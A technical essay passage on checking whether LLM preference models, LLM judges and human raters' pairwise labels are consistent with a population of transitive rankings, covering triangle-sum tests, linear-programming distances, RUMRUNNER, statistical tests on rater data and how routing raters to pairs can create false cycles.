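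Gaps this large occur in practice. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that changing the order of the responses moved the score of one trained judge, RRM-7B, by 46.2 points on an instruction-following benchmark. The scores of two versions of another judge, RM-R1-7B, moved by 9.9 and 11.9 points on a different benchmark. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), which compares chatbot answers that contain advertising, eight language-model judges gave inconsistent verdicts 31% of the time on average when the answers were swapped, and the most consistent judge did so 24% of the time.

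The direction of the gap is also worth recording. *BayesJudge* (2026) counted the comparisons of summaries in which swapping the order revealed dependence on position. Claude Haiku 4.5 had 908 and favoured the second position in 794 of them. DeepSeek V4 Flash had 142, split more evenly between the two positions. According to the survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest when the responses are close in quality. Order effects can also produce cycles. Wang and colleagues note that models with strong position biases are more likely to make intransitive choices.

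The closest published example of the whole check shows how much averaging can hide. In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) asked five language models which of two one-sentence moral violations was worse, using violations of seven principles such as loyalty and fairness. Six blocks of sentences, each in two orders, gave 12 sets of 21 choice probabilities per model, or 60 sets in all. They tested each set against all 5,040 rankings of the seven principles, and only 13 of the 60 could have come from a population of utility-maximising evaluators. Reversing the order changed the result in 5 of the 30 combinations of model and block.

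When Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets, four of the five models passed. One of them was Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had failed on all 12 sets separately. This is possible because averaging can only help a model pass. An average of passing predictions always passes, and an average of failing predictions can pass as well if their errors cancel. (Their average also pooled different sentences about the same principle, which is more drastic than averaging two orders of one pair.)

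A developer should therefore report the mean gap, the largest gap and the favoured position before averaging anything. The remaining steps should match training, using the average over both orders if training averages or randomises the order, and the predictions from a single order if training always uses that order.

The developer also has to extract a probability from the model. A classifier outputs one directly. For a language-model judge, Wasson and colleagues labelled the options "1" and "2", read the probability of each label as the first word of the reply, and rescaled the two to add up to 1. Before rescaling, the two labels together had at least 98% of the probability on average in every model. This method doesn't work for a judge that reasons before answering, because its choice depends on the reasoning it writes, which can vary between runs. The developer must instead run each comparison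 many times and use the share of runs that choose each option. With 2,000 runs, the standard error of that share is at most 1.1 percentage points.

### Adding up the triangles

The check is whether S = p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) lies between 1 and 2 for every triple. Ten responses contain 120 triples, so this takes almost no time. A developer who only wants a yes or no can stop at the first clear violation.

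The size of the violation matters, because very confident predictions can fail by trivial amounts. If p(a,b) and p(b,c) are both 0.9999 and p(a,c) is 0.999, then p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) is 2.0008, just over the limit of 2. The model has technically failed, but the violation is too small to justify retraining. Such near-misses may explain part of the failure rate in Wasson and colleagues' study. In 36 of their 60 sets, the majority choices followed a single ranking, yet at least 23 of those 36 failed the population test. A developer should choose a tolerance in advance, such as 0.02, and report how many triples exceed the limit and how many exceed it by more than the tolerance.

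### Finding the nearest population

The triangle sums settle the question for up to five responses. For larger sets, and to measure the distance for sets of any size, the developer can use a linear program. It chooses a weight w for every ranking and an error e(a,b) for every pair, and minimises the average error:

minimise (1/N) Σ e(a,b),

where N is the number of pairs. The weights must be non-negative and add up to 1. For each pair, the total weight of the rankings that put a above b must be within e(a,b) of the prediction p(a,b). If the minimum is zero, the weights describe a population that reproduces every prediction, and anyone can verify the pass by adding them up.

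In the symmetric cycle where p(a,b), p(b,c) and p(c,a) are all 0.70, the predictions sum to 2.1. The corresponding shares in any population sum to at most 2, so the errors must total at least 0.1, or an average of 0.033 per pair. Condorcet's three rankings, equally weighted, reach this minimum with shares of 2/3, but they are not the only nearest population. Weighting the same rankings 40%, 30% and 30% gives shares of 0.60, 0.70 and 0.70 in some order, with the same average error.

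This reasoning also works for larger sets. Give each pair a coefficient c(a,b) between −1 and 1. Let M be the largest total that any single ranking can collect, where a ranking collects c(a,b) if it puts a above b. As in McFadden and Richter's condition, no population's shares, weighted by these coefficients, can add up to more than M. If the predictions add up to more than M, the excess must come from errors, and because no coefficient is larger than 1 in size, the errors must total at least that excess. So

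average error ≥ (1/N) [Σ c(a,b) p(a,b) − M].

In the symmetric cycle, coefficients of 1 on all three choices give M = 2 and a bound of (2.1 − 2)/3 = 0.033. Choosing the coefficients to maximise the bound is the dual of the original linear program, and by strong duality the highest bound equals the smallest average error. The dual therefore finds the restriction that the predictions violate most, given the cap on each coefficient.

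For ten responses, the original program has more than 3.6 million weights, one per ranking. The dual has only 45 coefficients, but computing M still means finding the best of the 3.6 million rankings. This search can be represented as a graph with an arrow from a to b for each positive c(a,b), weighted by that coefficient. (A negative coefficient becomes a positive one on an arrow from b to a.) A ranking contradicts every arrow that runs from a lower response to a higher one, and removing those arrows leaves no cycles. The best ranking is therefore the one that requires removing the least weight. This is the minimum feedback arc set problem. In the symmetric cycle, removing any one of the three arrows breaks the cycle and leaves a weight of 2.

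### Adding one ranking at a time

*RUMs from Head-to-Head Contests* (Almanza, Chierichetti and colleagues, 2022) uses this structure in an algorithm, RUMRUNNER, that works without listing all the rankings.

1. Start with a single ranking.
2. Solve the linear program using only the rankings in the collection. This gives weights for them and a coefficient for each pair.
3. Search for a ranking outside the collection that collects more from these coefficients than any ranking inside it.
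4. If the search finds one, add it and return to step 2. Otherwise, stop.

Suppose that, for the symmetric cycle at 0.70, the collection holds the rankings a, b, c and b, c, a. Mixing them equally gives p(a,b) = 0.5, p(b,c) = 1 and p(c,a) = 0.5, with an average error of 0.233, the lowest any mixture of the two can reach. The mixture overstates p(b,c) and understates the other two, so the coefficients are 1 for a over b, −1 for b over c, and 1 for c over a. Both rankings in the collection score 0. The ranking c, a, b scores 2, so the algorithm adds it, and the average error drops to 0.033. Now all three coefficients are 1 and each ranking in the collection scores 2. No ranking can score 3, so the algorithm stops.

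In step 3, RUMRUNNER searches from random rankings and improves them by small changes, so it can miss a useful ranking and stop too early. It always returns a real population, so that population's average error is an upper bound on the true distance. Proving that no other population is closer requires solving the last feedback arc set problem exactly. Almanza and colleagues did this in under a minute for a dataset of 35 items, only 28 of which had a nonzero coefficient. It was infeasible for a dataset of 100 items, so they could not show that the true distance was above zero.

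RIPPLE, a slower algorithm in the same paper, is guaranteed with high probability to return a population whose average error is within any chosen margin of the best possible, in polynomial time. It solves the feedback arc set problem only approximately, which is enough because the average spreads the weight evenly over the pairs, so a slightly wrong answer on a few of them does little harm. If the developer instead wants to minimise the *largest* error on any pair, the weight can be concentrated on a few pairs, and Almanza and colleagues prove that the problem becomes NP-hard.

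RUMRUNNER reproduced every choice probability exactly on election data. This is less impressive if the data come from ballots that rank every candidate, because such ballots are already a population of rankings. On the other datasets, the average error was at most about 0.001. These were matrices studied in earlier work on pairwise choice, so the results can't be used to predict the error for a trained preference model.

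The average error can also be small when some failures are serious. 100 items form 4,950 pairs. If four separate triples each had shares that formed a cycle with complete certainty, the worst possible violation, the average error could rise by only 4/4,950, or 0.0008.

### Faster algorithms

Chang and colleagues replace the random search with an exact one. They use the network described earlier, in which each route adds the responses one at a time and so represents a ranking. Each arrow adds one response, and its score is what that response collects by coming before all the responses not yet added. The ranking that collects the most is then the route with the highest total score, which a graphics processor can find layer by layer. Because the search is exact, every round gives both an upper and a lower bound on the distance, and the developer can stop when the two are close enough.

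On a workstation with one consumer graphics card, the new method handled randomly generated shares for all pairs of 25 items in 0.3 seconds, 30 items in 15 seconds and 35 items in 12 minutes. The best existing method took more than two days for 35 items. A harder set of 35 items took the new method about two hours. Memory limits it to about 35 items, but few developers will want more responses than that to one prompt.

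Their program minimises squared errors, so its distances are not comparable with Almanza and colleagues' averages. Squaring has the advantage that only one set of shares is nearest. For the symmetric cycle, that set has a share of 2/3 for every pair, because the squared errors add up to less when the error is spread evenly than when it all falls on one pair.

Chang and colleagues also tested two language models, GPT-6 Luna and DeepSeek V4 Flash, on choices among 18 Apple Watches. For both models, they rejected the hypothesis that the choices came from a population of utility maximisers. This test is stricter than a pairwise one, since most of its 8,807 menus offered more than three watches and a single population had to fit the choices from all of them. They asked each model 2,000 times per menu, with the watches in random order to average over position effects. A developer whose raters choose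 from slates instead of pairs could also use *Approximating a RUM from Distributions on k-Slates* (Chierichetti, Giacchini and colleagues, 2023), which extends the polynomial-time guarantee to slates of any fixed size.

### What to report

The distance should come with its units (average or squared error), the number of responses per prompt, and a lower bound if the algorithm provides one. A distance of 0.01 with a lower bound of zero does not establish a failure unless some triangle sum is also out of range. The spread across prompts is also useful, because a mean of 0.01 could come from a small error on every prompt or a large one on 2% of them.

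For the worst triples, the report should include the responses, the three shares and the order gaps. A triple with S = 2.3 and small gaps needs a different explanation from one with S = 2.3 and gaps of 0.5.

For ten responses, the population never needs more than 46 rankings, one more than the number of pairs. Almanza and colleagues found that as few as ten rankings often come close even for larger sets. The rankings with the most weight can suggest which tastes would explain the predictions, such as one group that puts every short answer first. But other populations may fit equally well, so the fit does not show that these groups exist among the raters.

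### How far a pass reaches

A fixed model that outputs probabilities has no sampling error of the kind that affects human labels, since the same query gives the same answer. The uncertainty comes from the responses the developer didn't draw. Suppose a fraction v of triples violate the triangle inequality. The probability that 3,000 independent triples contain no violation is

(1 − v)^3000,

which is just under 5% when v is 0.1%. So if a developer tests 3,000 random triples and finds no violation, the violation rate is below about 0.1% with 95% confidence. This would take 18,000 queries in both orders.

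The triples must be independent, which in practice means taking one triple from each of 3,000 randomly chosen prompts. Twenty responses to one prompt contain 1,140 triples, but these overlap, so three such prompts would provide far weaker evidence than 3,420 independent triples. A violation rate below 0.1% still allows up to a thousand violations per million triples.

The bound holds only for the distribution that produced the responses, and training a language model against the predictions changes that distribution. Suppose the preference model fails only on triples that include one style of flattering answer, which the language model initially writes once in 10,000 responses. A test of 3,000 triples uses 9,000 responses and has a 41% chance of including no such answer. If the preference model scores the style highly, training will make it more common, and once half of all responses are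 in that style, seven in eight triples will contain at least one.

The developer should therefore repeat the check during training, on responses from the current language model. Methods like the one in *General Preference Reinforcement Learning* already compute the pairwise scores for each group, so the triangle sums require almost no extra computation.

### After a failure

The most direct repair is to replace the predictions with those of the nearest population. This guarantees a pass on the set and changes the predictions as little as possible overall. But it applies only to the responses in that set. If a, b and c form the symmetric cycle at 0.70, the repair, using squared error, lowers p(a,b) to 2/3. If the developer then tests a and b with a different response and that triple passes, p(a,b) stays at 0.70, so the same pair has two predictions. The repair can also worsen accurate predictions,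 because the program has no information about which of the three shares is wrong.

Refitting the model as a mixture of rewards avoids the inconsistency. The developer trains several scalar reward models and a weight for each, then predicts the weighted average of their choice probabilities. The mixture always passes the check on any set of responses, including new ones, and with enough components it can approximate any population's shares on a finite set as closely as desired. In their paper on pairwise calibration, Halpern and colleagues also fine-tune a separate language model for each reward.

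A mixture passes the check even when the raters' choices violate the restrictions, just as a single Bradley–Terry model would, so the check cannot reveal the violation. Its components are also hard to interpret. The review *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) cites a proof that different mixtures can give identical predictions, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) cites a result that pairwise comparisons alone cannot identify types of annotator. Even on artificial data generated by such a mixture, Chawla and colleagues recovered the components well only when there were four or fewer.

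Before choosing either repair, a developer should read the prompts behind the worst triples. If their order gaps are large, the cause is probably position, and randomising the order during training may be enough. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning* describes a judge trained this way whose scores stayed stable when the responses were swapped. If the gaps are small, the model may be scoring one pair on accuracy and the next on tone, and more labels on such prompts might help. Reading prompts is slow and can't rule out problems in the ones nobody read. After any retraining, the developer must repeat the check on new prompts, since the model may have learned only the old ones.

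## Testing the raters' own choices

A Bradley–Terry model passes the check whatever its raters chose, so passing is not evidence about the raters. A pairwise preference model may fail because it learned the labels badly, or because it learned them well from raters whose own choice probabilities violate the restrictions. To tell these cases apart, a developer has to test the raters' choices directly.

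Testing the raters' own choices is harder than testing a model. Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026) explain in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* that researchers can read a language model's choice probabilities directly from its output but must infer people's from repeated trials. Sampling error can then push an observed triangle sum above 2 when the true sum is below 2, or hide a real violation.

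### The data a test needs

The test needs at least one prompt with three responses, and labels from many raters on each of the three pairs. Preference datasets rarely meet this requirement. Developers often collect only two responses per prompt, which gives one pair instead of three, or only one label per pair, which is too few to estimate the share of raters who prefer one response to the other.

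Even a dataset with several raters can have too few labels per pair. Whitfill and Slocum's data on willingness to pay come from five labellers, so no pair can have more than five independent labels. In PRISM, where participants wrote their own prompts, each set of responses normally has one rater.

Five labels per pair are too few to tell whether a single triple violates the limits. If raters flip coins, the true shares add up to 1.5, but the observed shares will add up to more than 2 in 6% of triples and to less than 1 in another 6%. If the true shares are all 2/3, so that they add up to exactly 2, the observed sum will exceed 2 in 40% of triples. A large dataset would therefore contain many apparent violations even if there were no real ones.

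Raters can fail the test only if the developer asks them about each pair separately. If each rater instead ranks all three responses and the developer splits the rankings into pairs, the shares are an average of rankings and pass automatically. The same is true if raters score each response out of 100 and the developer splits ties evenly.

### How many labels are enough

Take the symmetric cycle in which 70% make each choice, so the true sum is 2.1. If n independent raters label each pair, the standard error of the observed sum is √(3 × 0.7 × 0.3/n), or √(0.63/n). A one-sided test at the 5% level rejects when the observed sum is more than 1.645 standard errors above 2. For the test to reject 80% of the time, the true sum must be another 0.842 standard errors above that cut-off. This means that

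0.1 = (1.645 + 0.842) × √(0.63/n),

which gives about 390 labels per pair, or 1,170 for the triple. The test then rejects if the observed sum is above about 2.07.

The number needed depends heavily on the size of the violation:

| True sum | Labels per pair | Labels for the triple |
|---|---|---|
| 2.05 | about 1,600 | about 4,800 |
| 2.1 | 390 | 1,170 |
| 2.2 | 91 | 273 |
| 2.3 | 37 | 111 |

Equal shares require the most labels. Shares of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.20 also add up to 2.1 but need only about 160 labels per pair, because shares farther from 0.5 vary less from sample to sample.

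The developer could instead spread the 1,170 labels over 390 triples from different prompts, using triples where a pairwise preference model predicts a violation. The developer would collect one new label for each pair and count how many of the three choices in each triple follow the predicted cycle. If the true probabilities of those three choices sum to at most 2 on every triple, the average count should be at most 2, apart from sampling error. That error is no larger than with 390 labels per pair on a single triple with the same average sum. An average well above 2 would show that the raters' true choice probabilities violate the inequality on at least some of these triples.

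This design suits cases where each pair gets only one label, but the developer must fix the direction of each cycle before seeing the labels. Otherwise, every chance cycle would count as a violation. Triples with sums well below 2 can also cancel out those above it, so the design works best when the model predicts well which triples will exceed 2 in the raters' choices.

### Why ordinary significance tests go wrong

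With five responses, 20 triangle inequalities have to hold at once. Testing each at the 5% level would produce too many false alarms. The usual correction is to test each at 0.25%, but detecting a sum of 2.1 then takes about 840 labels per pair instead of 390. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, recommend a single test of all the inequalities together.

Their statistic, G², is twice the difference in log-likelihood between two fits to the labels. The first fit uses the observed shares, and the second uses the shares inside the polytope that make the labels most likely. If the observed shares lie inside the polytope, G² is zero and no test is needed.

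For observed shares outside the polytope, the cut-off for G² must allow for the true shares lying on the boundary. Suppose the true shares lie in the middle of one flat face. In large samples, about half of all datasets fall on the inner side and give G² = 0. The other half fall outside, and their G² follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom. The correct 5% cut-off is therefore 2.71, not the 3.84 used in the standard chi-squared test. Where several faces meet, G² follows a mixture of more chi-squared distributions, called a chi-bar-squared distribution, with weights that depend on the angles between the faces.

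Regenwetter and colleagues' method requires a list of the faces, which is short for five responses and unmanageable for eight. Kitamura and Stoye (2016), in *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models*, developed a test that needs only the corners of the polytope, which here are the rankings. They designed it to find out whether a population of rational consumers could have produced the spending patterns in household surveys, but they suggest it for pairwise choices too. Applied to labels, it works as follows:

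1. Calculate the observed share for each pair.
2. Find the nearest population and record the squared distance to it, scaled by the sample size.
3. Simulate many datasets from a population close to that one, and record the distance for each.
4. Reject if the real distance is larger than 95% of the simulated ones.

We cannot tell from a finite sample whether the true shares lie exactly on a face or just inside it, and if they do either, simulating the datasets in step 3 with the ordinary bootstrap, which resamples the data, can give the wrong cut-off. Kitamura and Stoye's version gives every ranking at least a small weight, which moves the simulated population slightly inwards, and measures the simulated distances to a correspondingly smaller set. The test then treats faces that the shares nearly touch as faces that they do touch. Kitamura and Stoye prove that this controls the rate of false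 rejections in large samples. When they applied the test to British household spending, the estimated shares lay outside the set that rational consumers could produce, but not significantly so.

The same approach can test other hypotheses about the population. *Nonparametric Analysis of Random Utility Models Robust to Nontransitive Preferences* (2024) uses the squared distance and the modified bootstrap with a larger collection of consumer types, including some with nontransitive preferences.

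The test's main drawback is computing time, because every simulated dataset requires its own search for the nearest population. For a pilot experiment with 25 alternatives, Chang and colleagues cut the time from 57 hours to about 25 minutes. They also repeated the test on random subsets of about half the alternatives. The evidence against a rational population was usually weaker on the subsets, so testing small batches of responses can reduce statistical power as well as miss failures that appear only in larger sets.

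### Repeated choices between gambles

The best-known tests of human transitivity use gambles. In 1969, the psychologist Amos Tversky offered people five gambles in which larger prizes came with smaller chances of winning. He screened 18 volunteers, kept eight who seemed prone to intransitive choices, and had each choose 20 times between every pair. Some of the eight made majority choices that formed cycles, and Tversky concluded that individuals could be intransitive.

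Regenwetter and colleagues object that Condorcet's paradox can occur within one person. They imagine an academic who teaches in one building on Mondays, another on Wednesdays and a third on Fridays, and always meets her student at whichever of three places is closest. Over many weeks, her choices form the same cycle as those of Condorcet's three evaluators, with the same two-thirds shares, even though her preferences are transitive on any given day. The "population" here is one person's rankings on different occasions.

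When Regenwetter and colleagues tested Tversky's data against the linear ordering polytope, six of the eight participants had shares outside it, but only one was significantly outside at the 5% level. One of the other five violated a single triangle inequality, with G² = 0.71. A chi-squared variable with one degree of freedom exceeds 0.71 about 40% of the time, and the boundary correction halves this to a p-value of 0.20. Another participant violated six inequalities but had a p-value of 0.34 because all six violations were small, so the number of violations is a poor guide to the strength of the evidence.

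Regenwetter and colleagues then ran their own experiment with 18 unscreened students. Each student chose 20 times between every pair in three sets of five gambles. One set updated Tversky's prizes for inflation, another gave all the gambles the same expected value, and the third offered prizes such as film rentals and coffee. Unrelated choices separated the repetitions to make earlier answers harder to remember, and at the end each student played one chosen gamble for real. Two of the 54 datasets violated the restrictions significantly, both from the same student. At the 5% level, we would expect two or three rejections even if every student chose from a mixture of rankings.

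They also reanalysed 107 datasets that pooled choices from different people, which makes them more like preference labels. Twelve had choice shares outside the polytope, four of them significantly. The results were less favourable in a study of 12 birds, four of which violated the restrictions significantly.

A mixture of rankings fits most of these data, but the experiment could easily have missed small violations. Regenwetter and colleagues estimated its power by simulating data from 1,000 random points outside the polytope, and the test rejected 76.6% of them. None of the simulated datasets landed inside the polytope, which suggests that most of the points were far from it. If a triangle sum were 2.1, just above the limit of 2, about a third of samples with 20 choices per pair would still fall within the limit. The simple test of one sum would detect the violation only about 14% of the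 time.

### Are repeated choices independent?

The chi-bar-squared test treats a person's 20 choices on a pair as independent draws with the same probability. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, argues that these assumptions are wrong. Birnbaum divided each student's choices into 20 rounds and measured how often the choices in any two rounds agreed. For 15 of the 18 students, rounds that were further apart agreed less, as expected if preferences drifted during the session.

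Pooling choices from different people doesn't solve the problem if each person answers more than once. In another experiment, 327 people chose between a safer and a riskier gamble, and later faced the same choice again. If the two answers were independent, about 146 would have switched, but only 71 did. People differ, so someone's first answer helps predict their second. For the same reason, if 39 raters each judge the same pair ten times, their 390 labels may contain little more information than one label from each.

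Birnbaum prefers a "true-and-error" model, in which each person has fixed preferences within a block of trials but sometimes makes a mistake. If the error rate on a pair is e, a person switches between two presentations with probability 2e(1 − e), whichever gamble they prefer. The 71 people who switched were 22% of the sample, which implies an error rate of about 12%. With that error rate, and with 72% of people truly preferring the safer gamble, the model closely reproduces how many people chose the safer gamble twice, chose the other gamble twice, or switched.

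With three pairs, the same model can estimate how many raters truly hold each of the six rankings and each of the two cycles. Birnbaum considers this more informative than testing shares, since raters who choose in cycles can still produce shares that pass the test. However, each rater must judge all three pairs at least twice, and the method becomes difficult when there are more responses to compare. In *Testing transitivity of preferences on two-alternative forced choice data*, Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober count 1,023 free parameters for the possible patterns of choice among five options, compared with ten if the choices are independent.

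Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) defend the original analysis in *Reply*. They point out that the triangle inequality itself does not require independent choices or constant preferences, although the statistical test does. They checked independence by counting how often students switched between consecutive presentations of the same pair. Someone who independently chooses one gamble 70% of the time should switch about eight times in 20 presentations, while someone whose preference drifts will tend to switch less often. Of 540 checks, about 3% were significant, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. They also found that two further tests by Birnbaum, which had pointed to dependence in one set of gambles, did not give the same results for the same students on the other two sets.

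This reply only partly answers the objection. Each check used only 20 choices on one pair, so it could miss a slow drift that affected every pair slightly. Cha and colleagues acknowledge that they knew of no test of the triangle inequalities that did not assume independent, identically distributed choices.

For a single triangle, however, a developer doesn't have to assume that one person's choices are independent of each other. If many people each judge all three pairs once, the developer can count how many of each person's three choices match the cycle, and test whether the average is above 2. The test still assumes that different people choose independently of one another.

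Birnbaum (2020), in *Reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna (2018) using true and error model*, provides data for such a calculation. In Butler and Pogrebna's experiment, 100 people chose between gambles in 11 specially designed triples. One triple consisted of these gambles, with all three amounts in each equally likely:

- X: £15, £15 or £3
- Y: £10, £10 or £10
- Z: £27, £5 or £5

In the first round, 77 people chose Y over X, 75 chose Z over Y, and 85 chose X over Z. The shares add up to 2.37, with a standard error of about 0.08 when each person counts as one observation. The violation is too large to attribute to chance, even after allowing for this triple having been chosen as the most striking of 11.

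The participants then ranked the three gambles and made the same pairwise choices again. This time, the shares were 0.66, 0.50 and 0.59, which add up to 1.75 and pass the test. Birnbaum notes that the ranking task may have changed people's preferences. If it did, asking raters to rank responses could remove inconsistencies that separate comparisons would reveal.

Birnbaum found convincing evidence of intransitive preferences in three of the 11 triples, including this one, although the true-and-error model fitted this triple poorly. Human choices can therefore fail the test, at least with gambles designed to provoke cycles. These experiments do not show whether comparisons of language-model responses also fail it.

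### One choice per person

The simplest way to avoid dependence between a person's answers is to ask each person about only one pair from a triple. McCausland, Marley and Davis-Stober (2024) did this with 1,042 Canadian adults in *A population choice experiment for testing axioms of stochastic discrete choice*. The experiment covered 32 topics, such as pizza toppings, travel destinations and paintings, with five options for each. Each participant saw one set of options per topic, and about 40 people saw each possible set, including all ten pairs.

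Because each person contributes only one answer per topic, nobody could remember an earlier answer to a related question or change their preferences between two choices on the same topic. Differences between people also no longer create dependence between the answers within a topic. This greatly weakens Birnbaum's objection if the researchers assign people to pairs at random.

A developer could copy this design at little extra cost per label. To test 32 triples with 390 labels per pair, 1,170 raters could each judge one randomly chosen pair from every triple. This would take 37,440 labels, and no rater would see the same prompt twice. But the developer could not study individual raters' patterns of choice, which Birnbaum's method needs.

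The design tests the shares of a population, whereas the gamble experiments mostly tested individuals. McCausland and colleagues point out that if a population violates the triangle inequality, at least one individual in it must violate it too.

In McCausland and colleagues' data, the triangle inequality very probably held for most topics. They caution that this is less impressive than it looks. People's tastes differ, so a population's shares tend to be moderate, and the inequality holds automatically when every share is between one third and two thirds. On the larger sets of options, their evidence for a population of consistent evaluators was slight for any one topic but considerably stronger across all 32 combined.

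Forty labels per pair are also too few to detect small violations reliably. By the earlier calculation, the test would detect a triangle sum of 2.3 about 80% of the time, but a sum of 2.1 only about 20%.

Failing to reject does not establish that the raters' choices could come from a population of utility-maximising evaluators. Suppose 390 people label each pair and the observed sum is 2.03. The test does not reject, but the upper 95% confidence bound is about 2.10, so the data are still compatible with a violation.

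To support a pass, the developer has to show that the true sum is below 2. Failing to show that it is above 2 is not enough. An observed sum of 1.90 would be sufficient, because its upper bound is about 1.97. The developer has to show the same for the reverse cycle. If the raters were Condorcet's population, with a true sum of exactly 2, more labels would bring the estimate closer to 2 but could not reliably show that the true sum was no higher than 2.

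## Where the assumptions about raters fail

With more labels, a developer can reduce sampling error but still cannot learn who the raters were or why they chose as they did. To treat the result as evidence about raters' preferences, the developer must assume that the same population judges every pair, that each rater has a complete and transitive ranking, that choices express those rankings, and that the rankings do not depend on the pair shown or change over time.

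When one of these assumptions fails, the test can produce a false alarm or a false pass. A false alarm occurs when the shares violate the triangle inequality even though every rater's preferences are consistent. A false pass occurs when the shares satisfy the restrictions even though the raters' preferences are not consistent.

### The same population judges every pair

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) states the usual assumption in alignment research that a choice probability describes the whole population and each label is a random draw from it. Economists need a similar assumption about prices. The q in Bhattacharya's theorem is the share of people who would buy if *everyone* faced a given price and income, but a survey shows only the share who bought among people who actually faced them. Bhattacharya explains that the two shares are equal if the options people face are independent of their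 tastes, and that McFadden and Richter relied on the same condition.

Truthful raters with transitive rankings can produce cyclic labels if their preferences determine which pairs they see. Suppose that, among Condorcet's three evaluators, the pair a and b goes only to raters who prefer a, the pair b and c only to those who prefer b, and the pair c and a only to those who prefer c. Every label then favours the first response in its pair, so each share is 1 and their sum of 3 is the largest possible violation. No rater appears inconsistent, because each sees only two of the pairs; someone who ranks a over b over c, for example, sees only the first two.

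Routing pairs to raters by expertise can accidentally have the same effect as sorting raters by their answers. Suppose a patient asks about chest pain. Response a is full of medical terms, b is friendly but gives doubtful advice, and c is short and plain. The platform sends any pair that includes a to clinicians, who all rank c over a over b. The pair b and c contains nothing technical, so it goes to general raters, who all rank b over c over a. The labels again favour a over b, b over c and c over a. If both groups had judged all three pairs in equal numbers, the shares would have been 1/2, 1/2 and 1, which add up to 2 and pass the test.

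Language and working hours can also affect which raters see which pairs. Only bilingual raters can compare an English response with a French one, and a pair that appears at 9 a.m. Manila time reaches different people from one that appears at 9 a.m. Nairobi time. Outsiders can rarely check for this. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, note that detailed routing logs are often missing and that rater identities are not reliably available.

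The amount of routing needed to push the sum above the limit of 2 depends on the population. Condorcet's population is already at the limit, so if a tenth of each pair's labels come from hand-picked supporters and the rest from random raters, the sum rises to 2.1. If the population splits evenly on every pair, supporters of the favoured response would have to make up more than two thirds of the raters on each pair to exceed the limit. Routing can also hide a real violation. If nine tenths of the population would make each choice in a cycle, the true sum is 2.7, but a platform that balanced each pair's raters between the two opinions would record 1.5.

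A related problem arises when people write their own prompts. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) gives the example of medical experts, who ask about niche topics, receive answers full of jargon, and like such answers more than other users do. If the same people judge all of a prompt's pairs, this doesn't by itself cause a false alarm on that prompt. But a model that learns from many similar prompts may combine the experts' preferences on one kind of pair with other users' preferences on another.

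The remedy is to assign pairs to raters at random, as McCausland and colleagues' design allows. This is not enough if raters can then decline to judge a pair. The labelling guideline in *Learning When to Trust via Selective Context Preference Optimization* (2026) includes the option "Both bad / cannot judge", which is sensible but leaves a different set of voters on each pair. Suppose that in Condorcet's population, half of the people who would have chosen the less popular response use this option instead. If the developer drops their answers, each majority share rises from 0.67 to 0.80 and the sum from 2 to 2.4. The developer should therefore report how many raters abstained on each pair, and check whether the violation remains when every abstention is counted as a vote for the less popular response. In this example it does not, because the sum returns to 2.

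The developer can also test the assignment by giving every rater the same extra pair. The raters assigned to a and b should split on it in about the same proportions as those assigned to b and c. With 390 raters in each group, a gap of more than about seven percentage points would be unlikely to arise by chance.

If random assignment is impossible, the developer can sometimes adjust for the differences between raters. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe two conditions for this: the developer has recorded the characteristics that affect both who sees a pair and what they prefer, and people with each set of characteristics had some chance of seeing every pair. The developer can then calculate the shares within each group and average them, using the same group weights for every pair. This adjustment is impossible in the chest-pain example because no clinician compared b with c.

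Economists also use a method called the control function for characteristics that nobody recorded. Suppose half the raters tend to like response A and half B, and a one-dollar bonus for choosing A lowers B's share by ten percentage points in both groups. To make the choices closer, the platform offers the bonus to 90% of the raters who tend to like B but only 10% of those who tend to like A.

| Share choosing B | No bonus on A | $1 on A |
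|---|---|---|
| Raters who tend to like A | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Raters who tend to like B | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Everyone, if all faced the same offer | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Raters who actually faced each offer | 0.27 | 0.73 |

In the platform's records, a bonus on A seems to raise B's share from 0.27 to 0.73. This violates Bhattacharya's restriction, even though every rater prefers more money to less.

To apply a control function, the developer needs something that changes the bonus but is unrelated to taste, such as a bonus budget that varies randomly from day to day. The developer first predicts each rater's bonus from the budget. The residual, which is the part of the bonus that the budget doesn't explain, is larger for raters whom the platform expected to like B. Among raters with the same residual, differences in bonus come from the budget and are unrelated to taste, so the developer can estimate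 B's share at each bonus and each residual, then average over the residuals of the whole population. If the method works, this recovers 0.55 and 0.45.

This usually requires bonuses that vary over a continuous range, unlike the two levels in the table. It is also a poor fit for text-only comparisons, because routing changes which pair a rater sees, and that isn't a quantity. Random assignment is much safer for these comparisons.

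### Each rater has a complete, transitive ranking

Theoretical work on alignment often makes this a formal assumption. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) assumes that every labeller has a strict ranking of the responses, on the grounds that a model could not be aligned with even one person whose preferences were circular.

The triangle inequality is bad at detecting raters with intransitive preferences. Suppose half the raters always choose a over b, b over c and c over a, and the other half always choose the reverse. No rater has a transitive ranking, but every choice probability is 1/2, so the three probabilities sum to 1.5, midway between the limits of 1 and 2. Collecting more labels would only make the developer more confident that the inequality holds.

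The two groups need not balance exactly. If a fraction f of raters choose in one direction round the cycle and everyone else splits evenly, the sum is 3f + 1.5(1 − f), which stays within the limit of 2 until f exceeds one third. When the sum S is above 2, at least a fraction S − 2 of raters must have chosen in a full cycle, because a transitive rater contributes at most 2 to the sum and a cyclic one contributes 3. In the gamble experiment, the shares added up to 2.37, so at least 37 of the 100 people must have chosen in a cycle, although some of them may have done so by mistake.

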